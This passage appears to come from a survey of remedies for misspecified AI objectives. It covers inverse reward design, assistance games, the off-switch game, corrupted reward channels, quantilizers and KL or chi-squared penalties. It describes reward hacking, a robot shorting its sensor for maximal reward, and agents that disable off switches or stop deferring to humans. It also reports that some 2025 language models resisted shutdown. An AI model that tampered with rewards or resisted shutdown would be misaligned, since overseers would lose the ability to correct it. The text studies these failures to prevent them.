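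Attainability can be tiny if an outcome includes every detail. If the record contains 100 coin tosses, no agent could produce a particular record with a probability above about one in 10³⁰, and the required information becomes enormous. But the theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent learns nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Two records that differ in a single coin toss would then have unrelated values, which is nothing like what people want.

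Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second theorem in which the agent can generalise. The theorem divides outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The minimum now depends on the probability of reaching a group. Suppose a school cares only about whether a student has learned chemistry, and a capable tutor could achieve this half the time. With the same threshold and baseline, the minimum falls to less than 5 bits.

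Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalisation helps this much in practice. If the results of actions are certain, and all the outcomes in a group are attainable in exactly the same environments, then reaching the group is as hard as reaching any one of them. Some groups may meet the second condition, but a group doesn't if its outcomes differ in details that the agent doesn't control, such as the coin tosses. The theorems therefore support the conclusion that specifying a safe objective is prohibitively hard if human values divide outcomes into an enormous number of unrelated groups, each very hard to reach. Marklund and colleagues have not shown that human values are like this, and they leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

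Marklund and colleagues also assume that what people value is independent of what the agent can achieve, and that the agent is capable enough to find the best policy for its objective. Many current systems stop learning before deployment and do not explicitly optimise an objective afterwards, and Marklund and colleagues say further work is needed to establish when such systems are safe. Their theorems also apply only if the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment. The researchers expect an agent to do better if it can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and update its objective as people respond.

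## The fourth view: keep the agent uncertain about the utility

A school tells an agent to raise grades, and later complains that its students know nothing. If the agent's objective is fixed, the complaint doesn't change what it is trying to do. Supporters of the fourth view want the agent to treat both the instruction and the complaint as evidence about the true utility, which it never knows for certain. The agent assigns a probability to each function that might be the true utility, and updates these probabilities as people speak, choose and object.

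People already interpret each other this way. If a teacher says some of her students passed, her colleagues will assume others failed, because otherwise she would have said all of them passed. If a head teacher asks for higher grades, the staff don't assume he wants them to alter the marks. He chose a goal that would lead to good results in the situations he had in mind, which didn't include altered marks.

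### Working back from a goal to its purpose

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this kind of interpretation into a method for AI systems. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function, expecting the robot to meet only those two kinds of ground. The robot later comes across lava. Alice's function doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that follows the function literally will drive into it.

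But a function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour on dirt and grass. Alice's choice is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. The method rests on the assumption that designers tend to choose proxies that work well in the situations they foresee:

P(proxy | true utility) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour the proxy produces in the foreseen situations)

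Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. The agent applies Bayes' rule to this formula to find the probability of each candidate for the true utility, given the proxy it received. The exact calculation is usually too difficult, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it. In one approximation, the agent works out how it would have behaved in the foreseen situations under the proxy, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

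Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the agent infer which utility functions were plausible, then judge each path by the lowest score any of them gave it. Some of these functions penalise lava heavily, so the agent goes around it. If the agent maximised the average of the functions instead, it would behave as though that average were certain.

They tested the method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, while the test maps also had lava on 5 per cent of their area. In one version, the robot had a detector for lava but no information about what lava was worth. In another, it had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target, so a robot that relied on the latter would seek out lava.

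In both versions the inferring robot entered lava less often than one that maximised the proxy literally. It also did better in a harder version with no lava detector, where it received only 50 numbers describing each square. All the methods performed poorly when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes classified lava as the target.

These were small simulations without human designers. The method needs a list of candidate functions that includes something close to the true utility, and it assumes that designers make random errors rather than systematic ones. A cautious robot will also avoid good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold.

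### Caution and the choice of scale

Suppose the school chose to reward grades when its students could choose only how long to work, and all of them split that time 80:20 between understanding and drill. An agent now has to plan ten hours for a student who can also change the split. The agent considers three things the school might really want: knowledge, grades, or more free time for its students.

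The agent can more or less rule out free time as the goal, because rewarding grades made students work longer. Knowledge and grades explain the choice of reward equally well, because rewarding either would have led to the same behaviour among the 80:20 students.

A worst-case planner judges each plan by whichever is lower, knowledge (50 − 4y) or the grade (50 + 3y), where y is the hours of drill. With any drill, knowledge is lower, so the planner chooses no drill. That plan scores 50 on both and is the best one for knowledge.

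This success depends on how the two scales line up. Subtracting the same number from every grade makes no difference to which plan earns the best grade, but it can completely change the cautious plan:

| Points subtracted from every grade | Hours of drill in the cautious plan | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 14 | 2 | 42 |
| 35 | 5 | 30 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 |

With 70 points subtracted, the grade is the lower number for every plan with less than ten hours of drill, so the planner spends all its effort raising the grade. A utility function has no natural zero, so neither scale is the correct one. An agent that maximised the average of the two functions would avoid this problem, but it would still have to decide how many grade points are worth one point of knowledge.

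To compare worst cases, the agent needs a reference point at which all the candidate functions have the same value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried the robot's starting position, the typical result of its behaviour in training, and the range of all possible paths. Typical training behaviour worked best. They attributed this to the similarity between the test and training maps. In the school's case, this means subtracting 14 points so that the 80:20 split scores 42 on both scales. The cautious plan is then to keep the 80:20 split, as the pessimistic agent did under the second view.

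More evidence can reduce the need for caution. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes that designers write a separate proxy for each of several training environments, and that the robot combine them as evidence about one true reward. Suppose the school also chose the oral exam as the measure for students who could change how they divided their time. If the school wanted grades, this would have been a poor choice, because students who maximise their oral mark do no drill and get a grade of 50 instead of 80. The agent could then conclude that the school probably wants knowledge.

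### Assistance games

An agent could also ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be essential, and an *assistance game* is a model in which the agent has a reason to ask them. A human and an AI assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The assistant starts with a probability for each goal the human might have and updates it after each of her actions:

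P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

What the assistant learns from an action therefore depends on how it thinks the human chooses. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses a block-building task in which the human wants to build one of two shapes. Suppose the two shapes are equally likely, and she can start the first on the left or the right but the second only on the left. If she starts on the left and picks at random among the places that fit, the second shape now has a probability of two thirds. If she always tries to make her goal clear, she would have started the first shape on the right, so the assistant can be certain she wants the second.

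Under the first view, systems that learned from human ratings could get higher ratings by misleading people who saw only part of what happened. In an assistance game, the assistant's reward depends on the human's actual goal, so creating a false impression does not increase its reward.

For years researchers studied these games only in tiny examples, with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the human can see the plan of the house. The human and the assistant both gain a point for each block that either one places or removes correctly, and both lose a point for each mistake.

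A standard reinforcement-learning method failed. When the assistant doesn't know the plan, most of its attempts at building are wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts what the human will do next and which actions will earn rewards, and a search procedure uses the predictions to plan. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both methods on new houses with a simulated human:

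| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Standard method | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| Standard method with the best adjustments | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help. They rated it much more helpful than one trained to imitate recorded behaviour, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the human removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

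This is good evidence that an assistant can be useful while remaining uncertain about its goal. But the task was favourable because a finished house is fully visible, the human knows exactly what she wants, and the assistant trained on houses similar to those in the test. A school that wants its students to understand chemistry has none of these advantages. Also, nobody in the experiment had to stop an assistant that was about to do something harmful.

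### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that wants to maximise a human's utility. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, an amount the robot doesn't know, and switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the human will allow the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting is then worth the average of U or 0, whichever is larger, so

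E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the value of the better of the robot's other two choices. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. An agent with a fixed objective usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the objective afterwards, but this robot has a reason to leave the switch alone because the human will use it only when the action is bad for her.

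Russell illustrated the result with an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking immediately has an expected value of 10. If the assistant asks her first, there is a 60 per cent chance she will approve, and the average value when she does is 30. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

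The argument fails if the human's response has nothing to do with U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would do no better than a mixture of acting and switching off. Human decisions usually fall somewhere between the perfect and the random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

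gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U, and c is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choice depends on U. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. The second term is larger when the robot is very confident and the human is unreliable. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

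A robot can be too uncertain to be useful, because if it knows nothing about what people want, it can't choose good actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating the robot's uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They also pointed out that the off switch is the robot's only source of information in the model. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself.

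Later work relaxes other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any belief about U and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that, if human rationality is limited, the robot will remain under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about the human's utility, rather than just a single best estimate. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. For example, an assistant might know that the hotel has halved its price but be unable to tell Alice, so it would expect her to turn down a room she would actually like.

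### When the agent stops deferring

Neth, the philosopher cited under the third view for criticising proxy optimisation, is also sceptical of this remedy. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives two reasons why an AI agent uncertain about our preferences may still not defer to us.

First, the agent may not value learning. The off-switch result resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse information because of the small risk that it is misleading. Designers might have good reasons to build such an agent, since many people are cautious in the same way. Exact updating is also too demanding for any real computer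 in large problems, and an agent that knows it might update incorrectly can sometimes rationally prefer not to learn.

Neth's second reason is that the human's answer may be misleading. Alice might mishear the question, lie, or be mistaken about what she would enjoy. Suppose her answer is wrong with probability ε, whatever her real preference. Let G be the expected gain from bookings she would like, counting all others as zero, and L the expected loss from bookings she would dislike, counted in the same way. Booking immediately is worth G − L, and deferring is worth (1 − ε)G − εL. If booking looks better than doing nothing, the assistant should therefore defer only if

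ε ≤ L / (G + L)

In the first hotel example, G is 18 and L is 8, so the assistant should defer even if Alice's answer is wrong 30 per cent of the time. As it becomes more confident that she will like the hotel, it should tolerate fewer errors:

| Possible values of the hotel to Alice | Value of booking now | Value of deferring if she never errs | Highest error rate at which it should defer |
|---|---|---|---|
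| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

The second row is Neth's own example, in which the assistant values information but does not defer to Alice. If her answers are wrong 2 per cent of the time, the assistant still has no reason to avoid hearing her answer, but it should book the hotel whatever she says. Even if she refuses, there is about a 16 per cent chance that she would like the hotel, and she would then gain so much that booking it is worthwhile on average.

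Neth accepts that an agent with reasonable starting probabilities is right to ignore an unreliable answer when it has good reason to be confident. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers didn't have to specify people's preferences correctly. If the starting probabilities determine whether the agent obeys, designers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard.

Neth also considers the objection that agents might still defer in nearly every case. He answers that misleading signals are common and that a single failure could be irreversible, as in Russell's example of a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange. His argument refutes the claim that uncertainty guarantees deference, but it doesn't show how often a well-designed agent would refuse to defer, which depends on how confident the agent is and how often people make mistakes.

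### What behaviour cannot reveal

Anyone who wants to set those starting probabilities from observation has a further problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two things: what she wants, and a *planner*, which is the process that turns what she wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. Someone who watches a student spend ten hours on drill could explain it in several ways:

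| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| A high grade | She chooses the best plan |
| Knowledge | She wrongly believes that drill teaches chemistry |
| A low grade | She always chooses the worst plan |
| Nothing | She would do the same whatever she wanted |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any set of wants is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner (a rule for turning wants into actions). More observation doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the result holds even if the observer can predict what the person will do in every situation.

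Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A program that describes the student's behaviour needs only a small addition to say that she wants nothing and would behave that way regardless, so this is among the simplest explanations. Reversing both parts of the explanation that she wants high grades and plans well gives another of almost the same length, in which she wants low grades and plans as badly as possible.

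They also argue that the explanation we would consider sensible is much more complicated than these, because it would have to include many details of human irrationality. For example, experiments have found that an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for things, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the results about simplicity assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

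People can still judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An AI system would need similar assumptions, and it couldn't derive them from observation alone.

If the assumptions are wrong, the agent can become confidently mistaken. Suppose an assistant thinks that the students either all want knowledge or all want grades, with equal probability. It also assumes that each student independently chooses the best plan for her goal 90 per cent of the time and the worst plan otherwise. Three students then spend all their time on drill. Each choice multiplies the odds in favour of grades by nine, so the odds become 729 to 1. But the students may all want knowledge and have heard from the same teacher that drill is the way to get it. The assistant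 treats their shared mistake as three separate pieces of evidence. As in the hotel example, its confidence then gives it little reason to listen if one of them objects.

### Corrupted reward signals

The agent's own sensors can also give it wrong evidence. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward.

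If the reward signal can go wrong in any way, the robot can't learn what to do. Every possible world has a mirror image with the good and bad states swapped, but corruption makes every observation the same. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts the same way in both and loses in one whatever it gains in the other. It may suspect that the reward in the shower is false, but the reward for baking cakes could equally be the false one. Everitt and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss of any agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

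An agent that treats the reward only as evidence, as the fourth view recommends, can do almost as badly as possible even under assumptions that make the problem much easier: only a few states give false rewards, most states are fairly good, and the agent can go wherever it likes. If 100 states might give false rewards, the agent can lose 0.99 of a possible 1 point at every step in the long run. The agent learns about a state's reward only by going there, so nothing it sees elsewhere will contradict a false reading.

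The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. A supervisor's choices, stories, and careful human evaluations can all provide this *decoupled* feedback. If at most q states give corrupted information, the agent can learn a state's true reward by taking a majority vote among more than 2q other states from which it can observe that reward. For example, if at most two examiners are unreliable and the rest always judge correctly, five examiners are enough. The agent can also rely on a single observation from a state known to give uncorrupted information.

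This works well for a broken sensor, which misleads the agent only in certain places, but not for a person who makes the same mistake everywhere. If all five examiners think fluent writing shows an understanding of chemistry, the majority will be wrong.

### Giving up a single complete utility

All these methods assume there is one true utility function to find. Some critics of utility functions doubt this, partly because of impossibility theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist.

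Suppose we start with a small, very happy population. It seems no worse to add people who are less happy but whose lives are still worth living. It also seems better to share happiness equally if this raises the average. Repeating these two steps many times can lead to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and most people find it hard to accept that this is better than the starting point. No consistent ranking of the outcomes satisfies all three intuitions.

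A designer could give the agent several rankings, each with a probability. The conflict sets a minimum for the agent's uncertainty, because every ranking violates at least one of the three intuitions. The probabilities of violating each intuition must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one intuition must have a probability of one third or more of being violated. Alternatively, the designer could use a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Either approach shows the conflict more openly than choosing one ranking and hiding the violation, but the agent still needs a rule for what to do when its rankings conflict or leave a pair unranked.

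Unranked options also affect how an agent learns. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that developers who train language models on human preferences usually make people choose between two answers. A teacher may be unable to rank two students when one can derive every formula and the other applies them easily. If she has to choose, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The system will treat this as a sign that she is unreliable, which weakens its reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want systems that can represent two options as incomparable.

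Their second proposal concerns shutdown. They cite experiments in which several leading language models from 2025 sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They also build on a proof by Thornley that an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause people to press it. An agent with preferences detailed enough to make it useful will often have one of these two.

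Adding a penalty for disobedience to an ordinary utility function doesn't solve this. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the agent will still disobey for a task worth 1,001. Benavoli and colleagues propose a *lexicographic* utility, which compares options first by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match. No amount of success at the task can then justify disobedience. Such a utility is *non-Archimedean*, meaning that some differences in value are infinitely larger than others. The value of shutting down must also depend on the instruction, so that the agent has no general preference for being on or off. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to learn from examples of human preferences.

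A strict priority can also cause trouble when the agent is uncertain. If the agent counts even the smallest chance of disobeying, it may keep checking that it hasn't missed a shutdown instruction, because each check slightly reduces that chance and no task is valuable enough to justify a decision to stop checking. Designers could tell the agent to ignore chances below some level, but they would then have to decide how much risk of disobedience to accept.

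## The fifth view: limit how hard the measure is optimised

The remedies so far try to give the agent a better goal. Supporters of the fifth view expect the goal to remain imperfect, so they limit how hard the agent pursues it. A school might let a student raise a grade only by methods students ordinarily use, or tell her to stop once her grade has risen by a few points.

Limiting optimisation helps only if optimising a flawed measure a little gives better results than optimising it as far as possible. That depends largely on the errors in the measure.

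### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose a university scores 100 applicants and admits the one with the highest score. Each score V is an unbiased estimate of the applicant's knowledge U, so good and bad luck cancel out on average for every applicant. Even so,

average V(chosen) ≥ average V(best) = U(best) ≥ average U(chosen)

Here the "best" applicant is the one who knows the most. The first step holds because the chosen applicant has the highest score, the second because the scores are unbiased, and the third because nobody knows more than the best applicant. On average, the winning score overstates the winner's knowledge, even though no individual score is biased. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimiser's curse* in 2006.

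The effect can be large. As before, let knowledge average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and let luck have the same spread. The best of 100 scores is then about 85 on average. Half of the 35 points above the mean come from luck, so the winner's expected knowledge is only about 68. With 10,000 applicants and no maximum mark, the best score rises to about 104 and the winner's expected knowledge to 77. The score now overstates the winner's knowledge by more, but the university can still expect a better student.

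Smith and Winkler propose marking estimates down using Bayes' rule. This leaves the order of the scores unchanged if they are all equally noisy, but it can change who is chosen if some are noisier than others. Suppose one applicant scores 80 on an exam where luck has a standard deviation of 20, and another scores 70 on an exam where it is 10. The first applicant's expected knowledge is 56 and the second's is 60, so the university should prefer the applicant with the lower score.

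### When extreme errors are common

Stricter selection kept helping the university because luck followed a bell curve. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Luck would be heavy-tailed if, as in the earlier example, a few people had seen the exam in advance. (The last column below uses Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 10.)

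| Score | Expected knowledge if luck follows a bell curve | Expected knowledge if luck is heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 65 | 60 |
| 150 | 100 | 54 |
| 250 | 150 | 52 |

In the heavy-tailed case, a score of 250 is a sign of extraordinary luck and says almost nothing about what the applicant knows.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true utility, the expected true utility of the selected options returns to the average of all the options as the selection threshold rises. They call this catastrophic, but it leaves people no worse off on average than choosing at random. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail and true utility has no upper limit, expected true utility rises without limit.

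Whether luck is independent of knowledge matters as much as how heavy its tails are. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which luck affects only people near the average. In the university example, applicants whose knowledge is between 40 and 60 would have luck with a standard deviation of 20, and everyone else would score exactly what they know. The scores are unbiased at every level of knowledge, and luck has light tails. But nearly all the highest scores go to lucky applicants in the middle group, so stricter selection can't raise expected knowledge much above 60.

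*Goodhart's law* can therefore mean several things. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended this to errors that depend on the goal:

| Form of Goodhart's law | What happens as selection becomes stricter |
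|---|---|
| None | The measure stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum |
| Benign | The measure becomes uninformative among the selected options, but the goal still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | The goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, choosing cases with a very high measure still tends to give a high value of the goal, even if the goal and the error are correlated. For example, applicants with extremely high scores all know a great deal, although small differences between their scores are weak evidence of who knows more.

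Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a strong case. In their example, errors are heavy-tailed and options with a low true value are the most likely to have enormous errors, so selecting for a high measure selects for a low true value. In one version, doubling the threshold cuts the expected true value to about a quarter. In another, with lighter-tailed errors, the same doubling cuts it to about an eighth, because huge errors then occur almost only among the worst options. An exam would work like this if the students who knew least were also the most likely to buy a stolen paper.

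### Choosing from the top of ordinary behaviour

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that chooses an action with a high proxy score without searching for the highest. It starts with a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary behaviour. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by the base distribution.

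No action then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of ordinary behaviour

The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is. If one in 1,000 ordinary study plans would ruin a student's health, a quantilizer that draws from the top tenth will choose such a plan at most 1 time in 100, whereas a maximiser might choose one every time.

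The bound is less useful when the base distribution is poor. The table shows the results of applying the same rule, taking the top tenth by grade, to three groups of study plans. The plans in each group are spread evenly over the range shown.

| Base distribution | Average knowledge | Average knowledge in the top tenth by grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hours of work, 1 to 3 of them on drill | 42 | 38.4 |
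| Ten hours of work, 0 to 10 of them on drill | 30 | 12 |
| 6 to 10 hours of work, split 80:20 | 33.6 | 41.2 |

Maximising the grade leaves knowledge at 10, and quantilizing over every possible division of ten hours gives hardly more. Quantilizing over ordinary habits avoids most of this damage. Both use the same fraction, so the added safety comes from the habits. Quantilizing over habits still lowers knowledge from 42 to 38.4, because among students who all work ten hours, those who drill more know less. Quantilizing raises knowledge only in the last row, where grades and knowledge rise together.

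Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions separately, using the top tenth each time, some sequences of actions can become ten billion times as likely as before. The agent has to quantilize over whole sequences to keep the factor at ten.

Developers of language models often use a similar method called *best-of-n*. The model writes n answers, and an automatic scorer picks the one it rates highest. The scorer can only pick from these n answers, so no answer is more than n times as likely as it would be if the model wrote only one. The quantilizer's bound on expected harm therefore applies, with n in place of 1/q.

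Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also limited how far the average score can rise. They assumed that the probability of a score above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), apart from constants, where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The rise in the average score is then at most of order

(log n)^(1/θ)

With θ = 0.5, going from 100 to 10,000 candidates makes this about four times as large. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids severe cases of the failure Kwa and colleagues described. But their bound covers only the measured score, which can rise modestly while the true value falls. The bound also doesn't apply to tails as heavy as those in the university example.

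### Stopping early

Another option is to let the agent improve the proxy step by step and stop it before the true utility starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to work out when to stop. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward function is an arrow pointing in the direction that increases that reward fastest.

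The student's hours illustrate this. Her plan is a point (x, y), where x is the hours she spends on understanding and y the hours she spends on drill, and x + y can't exceed ten. As under the second view, the arrows for knowledge, (5, 1), and the grade, (5, 8), are 47 degrees apart. Suppose she starts with no work and always moves in the direction that raises her grade fastest.

1. She follows the grade arrow, adding 8 minutes of drill for every 5 minutes of understanding. Knowledge rises too, because the angle is less than 90 degrees.
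2. She reaches the ten-hour limit with 3.8 hours of understanding and 6.2 of drill. Her knowledge is 25 and her grade is 68.
3. She can now raise her grade only by moving along the limit, replacing understanding with drill. Her grade rises to 80 and her knowledge falls to 10.

In general, the path may meet many such walls, and each one turns it further from the proxy arrow. Proxy failure therefore becomes more likely as optimisation continues, and often follows a period in which the proxy worked well.

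Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true utility is at most θ. Moving at an angle φ to the proxy arrow can lower the true utility only if

φ + θ > 90°

The agent should therefore stop when its next step would break this limit. The direction along the ten-hour limit is at 77 degrees to the grade arrow, so the school could safely let the student continue only if it knew that θ was at most 13 degrees. Since θ is 47 degrees, the school should stop her when she reaches the ten-hour limit. This saves her from the fall to 10, but leaves her with half the knowledge she would have gained from ten hours of understanding.

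Karwowski and colleagues tested this on simulated grids, decision trees and randomly generated environments, with proxies at various angles to the true reward. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy might fall, even if most would keep rising.

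The designer also has to get θ right. If the real angle is larger than she thinks, the rule may do no better than unlimited optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward. A school could do this only if its experts could assess knowledge directly.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers who train language models on human feedback usually penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The model maximises

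average score − β × KL

KL = Σ P(o) × log(P(o) / Q(o))

where Q(o) is the probability of an answer o from the original model, P(o) is its probability from the new one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two models behave identically.

Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail if the scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model produces answers with a score above x with a probability of 1/x³. A new model produces them with a probability of 100/x and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average score by at least 100, whatever the value of x, but the penalty can be tiny:

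| Score x | How often the new model exceeds it | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.22 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.003 |
| 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.00004 |

Almost every answer is the same as before, so the higher score brings people almost no benefit. If scores followed a bell curve, extreme ones would be so rare that making them this common would require a larger and larger change to the original distribution of answers as x increased.

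Current scorers may not have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source scorers and found that their score distributions mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best example 1 per cent of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of about 13, a very small gain for that much divergence. But other researchers have seen true quality fall when models were trained against small scorers. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because the scorers' errors depend on true quality, in which case light tails don't guarantee against such a fall.

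A designer could put a maximum on the score, which removes the heavy tail. This works badly when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

A stronger penalty on rare behaviour avoids this difficulty. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average of (P / Q) − 1

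The average is over the new policy's actions. If the new policy is 100 times as likely as the reference policy to take an action, each use of that action enters the average as about 4.6 for KL and 99 for χ². If the new policy ever takes an action that the reference policy never takes, χ² is infinite. For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/q − 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that this penalty gives a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and measure both in standard deviations. The proxy is then r times the true reward, plus an uncorrelated remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). A change of policy can raise the average of that remainder by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so the rest of any gain in the proxy must come from the true reward:

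true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The table shows what this means for quantilizers when r is 0.8 and the proxy follows a bell curve.

| Fraction kept | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Top 30% | 1.16 | 0.30 |
| Top tenth | 1.76 | −0.06 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | −4.1 |

The guarantee is strongest at moderate optimisation pressure and has disappeared by the point where only the top tenth is kept. It is pessimistic because it assumes that the remainder is as misleading as possible. If the true reward also followed a bell curve and were linearly related to the proxy, keeping the top hundredth would raise the true reward by 2.1.

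Even the perfect correlation among the 80:20 students gives no guarantee for a student who spends all her time on drill, because none of them did this and χ² is therefore infinite for her. The recommended penalty strength is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, says the penalty keeps the agent close to the reference policy when the correlation is weak.

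What the penalty compares also matters. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the policies' *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. They proved that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a similar guarantee.

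The table compares the true reward from several methods in four of the five tests, where higher is better. The proxies were average traffic speed, a pandemic policy score that ignored political costs, a glucose score that prioritised saving money on insulin, and a small model that scored chatbot answers.

| Test | No limit | Reference policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Training on the true reward |
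|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
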